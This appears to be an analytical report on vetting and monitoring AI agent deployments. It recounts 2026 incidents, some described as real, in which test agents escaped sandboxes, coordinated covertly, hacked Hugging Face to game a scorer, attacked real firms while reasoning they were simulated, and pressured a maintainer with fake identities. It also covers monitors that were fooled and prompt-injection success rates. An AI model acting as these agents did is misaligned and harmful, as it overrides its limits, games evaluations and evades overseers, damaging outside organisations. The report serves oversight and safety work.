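A provider could check authorisation more directly by asking the owner of the target system to confirm it. Website owners already prove that they control a site by publishing a code on it, and an agent could look for a similar code before attacking a server. This would not work for every job. Someone analysing malware has no target whose owner could give permission, and some companies want tests that their own staff don't know about. But for many ordinary penetration tests, the provider could verify permission instead of relying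 on the user's stated purpose.

It is doubtful whether the current programmes would have stopped the 2025 campaign. To get Red Team Access, the hackers would have had to do much more than claim to work for a security firm, but they would have needed it only if the ordinary model refused their requests. OpenAI's 1.5% figure comes from requests that were openly about advanced attacks, and a model may not recognise the same work when someone divides it into routine jobs. Verified access therefore depends on how well the standard safeguards detect disguised attacks by people who never apply.

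Attackers can also avoid verification by taking over a verified user's account. An article published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, calls this the most obvious way into such a programme. OpenAI has responded by requiring individual users to log in with a physical key whose credentials can't be copied to another device. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for its lowest tier, and will stop letting that tier use long-lived access keys, which a thief could use from anywhere. These measures should stop most thefts that rely on stolen passwords. They won't stop a user who lends out an account, or an intruder who controls a computer where the user is already logged in.

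Providers make mistakes too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected individuals, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI apologised but did not give the number of people affected in its notice. On their programme pages, the two companies also don't report how many applicants they refuse or how many approved users they later remove for misuse. Those figures would be a first step towards calculating the rates of misses and false alarms, but would not be enough on their own.

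### Researchers left outside

O'Shei, by contrast, worries that verification favours companies that can afford expensive contracts and compliance work. These companies depend on open-source software, much of it written by people with no security budget. If attackers get similar tools, the volunteers who maintain that software will have to deal with the flaws AI finds in it without having the best tools themselves.

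The rules support part of this criticism. Neither company lets individuals, however skilled, apply for the tiers intended for advanced attack work. Individuals with Daybreak Blue access get fewer refusals from some OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to the newer GPT-6.2 models. In OpenAI's August test, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2%, so it would have given honest and dishonest users alike little extra help with those tasks.

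An applicant's location and customers can also count against them. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company is tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert an applicant's access or force the applicant to share it, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These security concerns are reasonable but unrelated to whether an applicant is honest, so a researcher could prove they were telling the truth and still be refused because of where they live.

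Both companies reply that they are trying to reach as many defenders as they safely can. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a limited "defender's window" to strengthen computer systems before advanced attack tools become widely available. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for defensive work when it launched its programme, and its standard models can still do everyday security tasks. The company concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks but considers broad access for defenders crucial.

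Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Applicants it turns down can reapply after a week.

These measures address much of O'Shei's criticism about maintainers, who mostly need to find and fix flaws in their own code. They do less for independent researchers whose work involves writing exploits. O'Shei and OpenAI both expect similar models to become widely available. OpenAI bases its argument about a limited window on this assumption, and O'Shei welcomes a head start for defenders but points out that everyone else must be able to cope once it ends.

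An approved tester with an honest purpose and a valid contract can still do damage if the agent strays beyond the systems covered by the contract, as agents did during genuine security tests in 2026. Checking the tester's identity does not reduce this risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained that model to stay within the limits researchers set.

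## The 2026 agent incidents: harm from tasks with an honest purpose

In 2026, agents attacked outside organisations while working for people who had been truthful about their purpose, unlike the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests for OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK's AI Security Institute, and one was doing health research. Checking the stated purpose more carefully would not have prevented the attacks, because the harm came from how the agents behaved and what they could reach.

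### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret data called a flag. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards the model needs. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests because they would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access.

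Instead, agents in separate sandboxes began exchanging messages, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the same test, so only a small share took part. But of the agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

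Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave each other messages in an internal store from which all the sandboxes downloaded software. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

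Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, but the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, while OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for the answers.

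Clearer instructions might not have helped. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope, but they went ahead, using previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details that people had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

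The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that it made mistakes and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The number of agents still seems reliable, because OpenAI said that METR's figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

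### Which safeguards failed, and what OpenAI knew in time

With the filters off, OpenAI depended on isolation and monitoring. Isolation failed because the software store was connected to the internet, and agents found flaws that let them send their own requests through it. Monitoring failed too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test a week later, after an alert about what agents were doing inside its systems.

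OpenAI's report makes it possible to separate what its staff knew before the break-in from what they learned afterwards.

| Date | What agents did | What staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried to get around an internet block and left notes in the software store | Not stated |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, one team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
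| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline |
| July 7–8 | Started new ExploitGym runs and reached the internet again | OpenAI had blocked the known flaws and approved the restart |
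| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the attack |

The whole sequence would have been hard to predict. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. One of the investigators, who wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had seen reports that agents were leaving each other notes but thought they might be garbled.

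But even without predicting all that, a reviewer deciding on July 7 whether to restart the test had enough reason to extend the pause, or at least to monitor the new runs closely. Responders already knew that agents taking the same test had escaped their limits and seized control of the store, and that the new runs would use a rebuilt version of it. OpenAI also knew that it had trained its internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not then understand the significance of the message board, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

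The May incidents are even stronger evidence against judging danger by stated purpose, because the agents were not taking hacking tests. On May 8, an agent in training couldn't open the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break out through the software store to reach them. The attempt failed, but a reviewer who knew only the agent's task would have had no reason to expect it.

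In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. The purpose was the same in both conditions. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is weaker evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

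### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and is therefore a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. He also accuses the company of deception in its promises about safety and security, but not about the purpose of the test.

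*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The events of June and early July support much of that claim, although "entirely" goes too far if it includes the scale of the cooperation between agents. Bonta also described the attack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Those incidents support his argument about foreseeability only to the extent that OpenAI knew of them before July. It discovered at least one earlier breach, in Australia, when it reviewed its records afterwards.

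OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI is right about the other labs, but that also makes it harder to present the attack as a surprise. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI acted unlawfully.

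### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic also found attacks on real organisations in its records. In July, it reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. It found a fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

In all four, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target in an exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. According to them, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As in OpenAI's test, the usual cyber safeguards were off. The table follows the assessment Anthropic published in September.

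| Model | What it did | How it described the target in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a company with a name like its fictional target's, and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
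| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | Part of a copy of the internet, until it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

The stated purpose of these tests was accurate, but the instructions wrongly said that the test environment had no internet access. A reviewer who read them would have recorded this claim and perhaps approved the tests because of it. Someone could have found the error in a minute by trying to open an outside website from there.

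Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the attack and edited the evidence it received. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding attack were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and says that Mythos 5 was also reckless. Asking the model about harm was also an unreliable check, because its answers were inconsistent and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them.

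Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic had already published milder examples of both problems, but its checks before release did not reveal anything this severe. Those checks had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying the newer models' rate to the real world, because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment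 was simulated. Even rough rates would be very useful to someone approving a test now, but nobody had them when these tests ran.

Anthropic also tested new monitors on the records. One, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Like a reviewer who accepts a false stated purpose, it relied on the account of the party it was checking.

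### The UK test with internet access switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. It had run a single hacking challenge 122 times, using agents based on several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to institute figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

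Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts its own accidental internet connection with the UK test, which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The UK institute had also disabled the cyber filters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" given those two choices.

Willison wrote after the event, but the institute knew both facts beforehand. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, a week before the institute detected its own incident. Anthropic's first report on Mythos 5 came out two days too late to serve as a warning. The institute therefore had good reason to think an agent might attack an outsider, but less reason to expect it in any particular run, since the other 112 runs produced no such action.

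### A health research task and an Australian government portal

All the tests so far involved hacking, so their purpose gave some indication of what might go wrong. On June 18, an OpenAI agent whose task gave no such indication broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials said the agent was carrying out a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

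OpenAI found the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, so the agent was probably not working for a customer, though this is unconfirmed. OpenAI informed the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox. These dates come from *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, which compiled press reports and OpenAI's own account.

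A reviewer would have had little reason to object to this task. Health researchers routinely use government statistics, and the portal exists to provide them. The agent's purpose explains why it went to the portal, but not why it broke in. The best available warning came about three weeks earlier, when a team at OpenAI saw agents getting forbidden internet access. Even that would have been a weak signal if the Medicare agent ran on a different model.

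### What a reviewer could have learned beforehand

The table compares the warnings that were available before each incident.

| Incident | Purpose | Network access | Safeguards | Earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Suggested hacking, but only inside the test | Limited, but agents had already got around the limits | Filters off | Strong warning from the same test |
| Anthropic's four | Same | Believed to be off, but on | Filters off | Faint warning from milder cases |
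| UK institute | Same | Deliberately on | Filters off | Some warning from another company's models |
| Medicare | No warning | Enough to reach the portal | Unconfirmed | Some warning from other agents |

The harmful runs had the same purpose as the harmless ones, so a reviewer could not have told them apart by purpose. All 141,006 runs were hacking tests, and six of them made up the three incidents that Anthropic found first. Checking for disabled filters would not have helped either, because switching them off is standard practice in such tests. A screen that flagged every hacking test without filters would have had a precision of about 0.004%, or one harmful run in about 23,500 flagged.

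The risk of such an incident does not justify cancelling 141,006 tests, but it does justify checking the network before they start. The check takes little effort, and one check can cover every run that uses the same environment. It would have exposed Anthropic's configuration error. It would probably have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the direct route to the internet was closed and the agents had to find another. The useful evidence there was what agents had done in the same test a few weeks earlier. At the UK institute, a check would only have confirmed that internet access was on, as intended. It would have been more useful to ask whether the agents needed full access or only the few sites that the challenge required.

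## How screening and later monitoring work together

Screening relies on what people know before a deployment starts. Monitoring means checking what an agent does after approval, so it can use evidence that appears later, such as the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The stated purpose is useful for monitoring too, because whoever monitors an agent needs to know what it is supposed to be doing.

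### What a declaration is still good for

Even when a stated purpose predicts harm poorly, screeners can use it to sort honest applicants, and it can trigger legal duties, as it does under the AI Act. Monitors can also check an agent's behavior against its stated purpose. For example, reading thousands of medical records is normal for a hospital's billing agent but alarming for a furniture shop's.

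The standard has to be specific to be of much use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each has an automatic permission check, in which a model reads the user's request and blocks actions the user hasn't authorised. The agents carried out 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, from requests that were often vague about limits. In one task, the user asked the agent to clean up old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check allowed it.

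The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that were out of bounds. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so the checks had no access to those rules. Switching to stronger models didn't solve the problem. The researchers then added a statement of limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular user and project. On the same actions, the share of out-of-bounds actions that the checks approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of permitted actions that they blocked fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-bounds action.

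These conditions were favourable because the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, and every request was honest. A hostile deployer would write limits broad enough to cover the harm. Stating a limit also doesn't guarantee that the check enforces it. Codex's check rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and still approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the possible damage to be small or reversible.

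Even so, the experiment suggests that programmes should ask deployers to declare what an agent may and may not do, instead of just a general purpose such as "customer support". If the declaration is "reads orders, may refund up to €50, never exports customer lists", a monitor can easily recognise a violation, whether the deployer lied or the agent made a mistake.

### Adding monitoring to the example

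In the earlier example, the screen passed 18 of the 20 harmful deployments and 9,481 harmless ones after the harmful deployers reworded their statements. Suppose the programme monitors every deployment that passed, and the monitoring detects 80% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 2 | 499 |
| Passed, then flagged by monitoring | About 14 | About 95 |
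| Passed both | About 4 | About 9,386 |

About 13% of the deployments that monitoring flags are harmful, compared with 0.4% of those the screen flags. Among deployments that pass both stages, about one in 2,600 is harmful, compared with one in 500 before screening.

If harmful deployers have adapted to the screen, monitoring accounts for nearly all the harmful deployments caught. Without the screen, it would catch 16 of the 20 and raise about 100 false alarms. Adding the screen raises the average number caught by less than 0.5 and flags 499 honest deployers. The screen helps much more if harmful deployers haven't adapted to it. It then catches 14, monitoring catches about 5 of the other 6, and only about 1 gets through.

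Monitoring can also show which of these situations a programme is in. If monitoring catches 14 harmful deployments that all had clean applications, and the screen flagged only 2, then the screen missed at least 14 of 16.

The calculation assumes that people who can fool the screen are no better than others at hiding what their agents do. If they are better at it, and monitoring detects only half of the 18, 9 get through.

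### What delay costs

A screen stops a harmful deployment before it starts, but the 14 that monitoring catches are already running. If harm accumulates steadily,

harm before detection = rate of harm × delay

An agent that sends 200 fraudulent messages an hour will have sent 600 if someone stops it after three hours, and 14,400 after three days. Delays in other fields have been far longer. According to auditors, EcoHealth's report of excess virus growth reached NIH nearly two years late, and BIS took almost as long to put one company on its watch list.

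How much harm monitoring prevents depends on how quickly it catches harmful deployments, as well as how many it catches. Suppose each of the 18 harmful deployments would do one unit of harm a day for 100 days, or 1,800 units in total. If monitoring catches 80% of them after two days, it prevents 78% of the harm. If it catches the same 80% after 50 days, it prevents 40%. If each deployment instead does all its harm in the first hour, catching it after two days prevents none.

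Detecting a single irreversible act sooner after it happens doesn't help, except perhaps by preventing a repeat. The ride-hailing company Uber ran into this problem with agents used by its staff. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's monitoring system, which covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. The system found hundreds of passwords and access keys that had accidentally gone outside the company. Uber could replace them, but outsiders could often have seen them before an alert appeared, because the system collects records only once an hour and a leak takes a second.

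Uber therefore added a simple filter that looks for passwords and keys in a request before the agent's model receives it. The filter flagged 212 suspected passwords and keys, of which 206 were real (97.2% precision). Nobody knows how many it missed.

### Checking each action before it happens

Many agents ask their users to approve risky actions, but people soon stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. In Anthropic's coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The product's automatic check blocked 89% of the same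 commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably exaggerates the difference. But another of Anthropic's figures also suggests that repetition is the problem. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to think harder about one description of what an agent will do than about its fiftieth request to act.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. A model read the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examined only the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also cleared some dangerous ones, so misses rose from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further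 than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

| Check | Tested on | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
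|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's system | 42 attacks, 260 harmless tasks | 33% | 0% |
| Uber's system | 38 attacks using hidden instructions, 55 harmless tasks | 0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code, earlier version | 52 overreaching actions, 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not given |
| Human testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86% | Not given |
| Three coding agents, vague requests | 143 out-of-bounds actions, 217 permitted ones | 67–92% | 10–42% |
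| The same agents, limits stated | The same actions | 8–26% | 2–3% |

The miss rates vary so much mainly because Anthropic's planted commands were obviously dangerous, while most of the actions in Yang and colleagues' test were wrong only because they broke a rule that nobody had stated.

Results can also look much worse in daily use than in a test. Uber's system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but when Uber's analysts reviewed real alerts, 49% were false. Both results are possible because a system with no false alarms in 260 tries could still have a false alarm rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 a day at Uber's volume. Another 17% of the alerts correctly flagged activity that wasn't malicious, mainly by Uber's own security testers. A stated purpose would help here, because an analyst who knows that a team's job is to attack the company's systems can close such an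 alert quickly. However, the analyst could just as quickly close an alert caused by an intruder who has taken over a tester's account.

### Logs, and tracing an agent to its deployer

Monitoring depends on records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log an agent's inputs, the tools it uses, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejects. Deployers should protect these logs from tampering, since an agent with enough access could alter the record of its own actions. Where many agents work together, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each running copy its own lasting identifier, so that investigators can tell which of several identical agents took an action.

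Good logs also improve incident reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that a report should trace the whole sequence of events and preserve everything the model could read at the time. A web page with hidden instructions may be gone the next day, and without a copy nobody can tell whether the agent made a mistake or someone misled it.

Outsiders harmed by an agent don't have these logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is usually split between the victim, who sees what the agent did but not whose it is, and the company that runs the model, which has the account information but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. During the Hugging Face attack, nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

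Their solution is to put distinctive text where the agent will read it. For example, if an agent is harassing a company's support staff, an authorised investigator could include an unusual reference code in a reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, and the model's provider searches its logs for the code within a short period and finds the account. A hostile deployer might strip out such codes, so the researchers also developed markers based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone, which are hard to remove without making the agent worse at its task. In their tests, simple codes identified the session almost perfectly when the deployer wasn't trying to hide. The method works only if the provider keeps logs and cooperates, and if the agent is still reading what the investigator writes, so it would do little about an attack that has already ended.

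Identifiers that agents carry openly would be simpler, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), such schemes are too new to assess. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 leading agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most don't even disclose by default that they are AI.

### What providers can see, and the cost to privacy

Model providers can study agents across thousands of customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending an email) by customers' agents. Claude classified only 0.8% of these actions as irreversible and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These figures are reassuring about the average agent, but by this estimate the sample still included about 8,000 irreversible actions.

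The analysis shows less about any particular deployment. Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so an attack split across several requests looks like unrelated requests. It also can't always tell real actions from tests. One of the riskiest groups of actions involved hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking software features, but Anthropic thinks many of these cases were security tests. A customer's stated purpose might help a provider tell the difference, if the provider had checked that purpose.

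Privacy protections limit the analysis further. Anthropic's tool, originally called Clio, groups similar conversations and summarises each group. Anthropic says its usage research looks only at broad patterns and never at an individual customer's behaviour. It drops groups with too few customers, so something that only one deployer does will not appear. The tool is better at finding misuse on a larger scale, and *Clio* (2024) reports that it uncovered spam operations spread across several accounts.

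Even summaries can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations. Anthropic has since let three outside research teams study real usage data and commissioned an extra privacy audit, in which the auditors could not identify any users. The *CLIOPATRA* researchers reply that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations in the data, as their attack requires. Full logs are a more obvious risk because they can contain everything a customer's own customers typed. Uber keeps its logs for 13 months, removes passwords where it can and lets only security staff read them.

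None of this provider monitoring works if the deployer runs an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own computers.

| Who is watching | Model on a provider's servers | Open-weight model on the deployer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the model | Requests and answers, linked to an account | No outside company involved |
| The deployer | Everything it logs | Everything it logs |
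| Websites and services the agent uses | The agent's actions there | The agent's actions there |

Who can monitor an agent depends on where its model runs. Many deployers rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which can keep logs just as OpenAI can. When an employee runs a model on an office computer without permission, the employer may still find it, but not easily. In a small trial with 12 agents, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) found that some detectors missed an agent with a local model because it didn't make the internet connections they were designed to detect. When a criminal runs an agent on their own computer, there is no employer to monitor it, so only the websites and services it contacts can do so.

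### What else predicts harm

If a stated purpose is weak evidence, reviewers need better questions. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, starts with what untrusted material an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, and how far any damage could spread. An agent that reads nothing an attacker could have written has almost no risk of being hijacked through hidden instructions, though it can still make mistakes.

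The best measurement of how much permissions matter comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Testers hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read while working on 72 tasks, and tried each task ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 19% of the attacks when it had full access and 5.8% when there was an automatic check on its actions, although the tasks and their purpose were the same. The model also mattered, since Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% without the check. Anthropic paid for the test and sells the models that did better, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two results doesn't depend on which company's models are better.

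The case for reversibility is mostly logical. When an agent mistakenly deletes records, the deployer loses an hour if it can restore them from a backup, but may lose the business if it can't. Reversibility affects the severity of harm more than its likelihood, and a reviewer can test it by trying to restore something.

Evidence on whether more capable models cause more harm is mixed. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed cases from a public database of AI incidents and concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with capability, and that the context and governance of a deployment mattered more. Many of the harms came from simple systems with one job. For example, Starbucks's shift-scheduling software left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. In a random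 sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI system that made errors, malfunctioned or was biased. Most incidents were unintentional, and better detection of lies would have prevented few of the unintentional ones.

Hoffmann's conclusion rests on examples rather than a calculated correlation. The database relies on press reports and omits systems that caused no harm, so nobody can use it to tell whether more capable systems cause harm more often. The database also predates the agent incidents of 2026, in which capability mattered because a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. A reasonable reading is that capability is a weak predictor of whether an ordinary deployment will go wrong but a strong predictor of how bad the worst case could be.

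A deployer's record, like an export watch list, is useful mainly against repeat offenders. If ClawHub had banned its twelve worst accounts after their first offences, it could have kept out most of their malicious skills, unless the attackers had opened new accounts. Nobody seems to have measured how well a deployer's record predicts harm from agents.

### The AI Act's duty to keep watching

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties depend on the high-risk classification, which legislators have delayed.

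The Act uses the provider's stated purpose to decide which systems need monitoring, so a provider that describes its product too narrowly may also avoid the monitoring that would have shown the description was wrong. The provider also relies on deployers for much of its monitoring data, and a deployer that uses an agent for an undeclared purpose has little reason to share that data.

### When a change should trigger a new review

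Six months after a reviewer approves a deployment, its users may have changed the safeguards that the reviewer relied on. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users aren't necessarily careless, since they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

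Reviewing every change would be impractical. If each of the 9,499 deployments that passed the screen changed something once a month, the programme would face about 114,000 reviews a year. It could instead review only the changes that increase what could go wrong:

- a new tool, or permission to change records that the agent could previously only read
- the removal of an approval step or a backup
- access to sensitive data, or to material that outsiders can write
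- a different model
- a task outside the declared limits

If one change in 20 met these conditions, there would be about 5,700 reviews a year. Software can detect most of these conditions from the agent's settings, without relying on the deployer to report them.

A new task is harder to detect than a new permission. The personnel department's agent was approved to summarise job applications. If a manager gives it permission to send rejection emails, that change triggers a review. But if the manager asks it which applicants to reject and then sends the emails personally, no setting changes. The new use would appear only in the logged requests, and someone would have to compare a sample of them with what the department originally declared.
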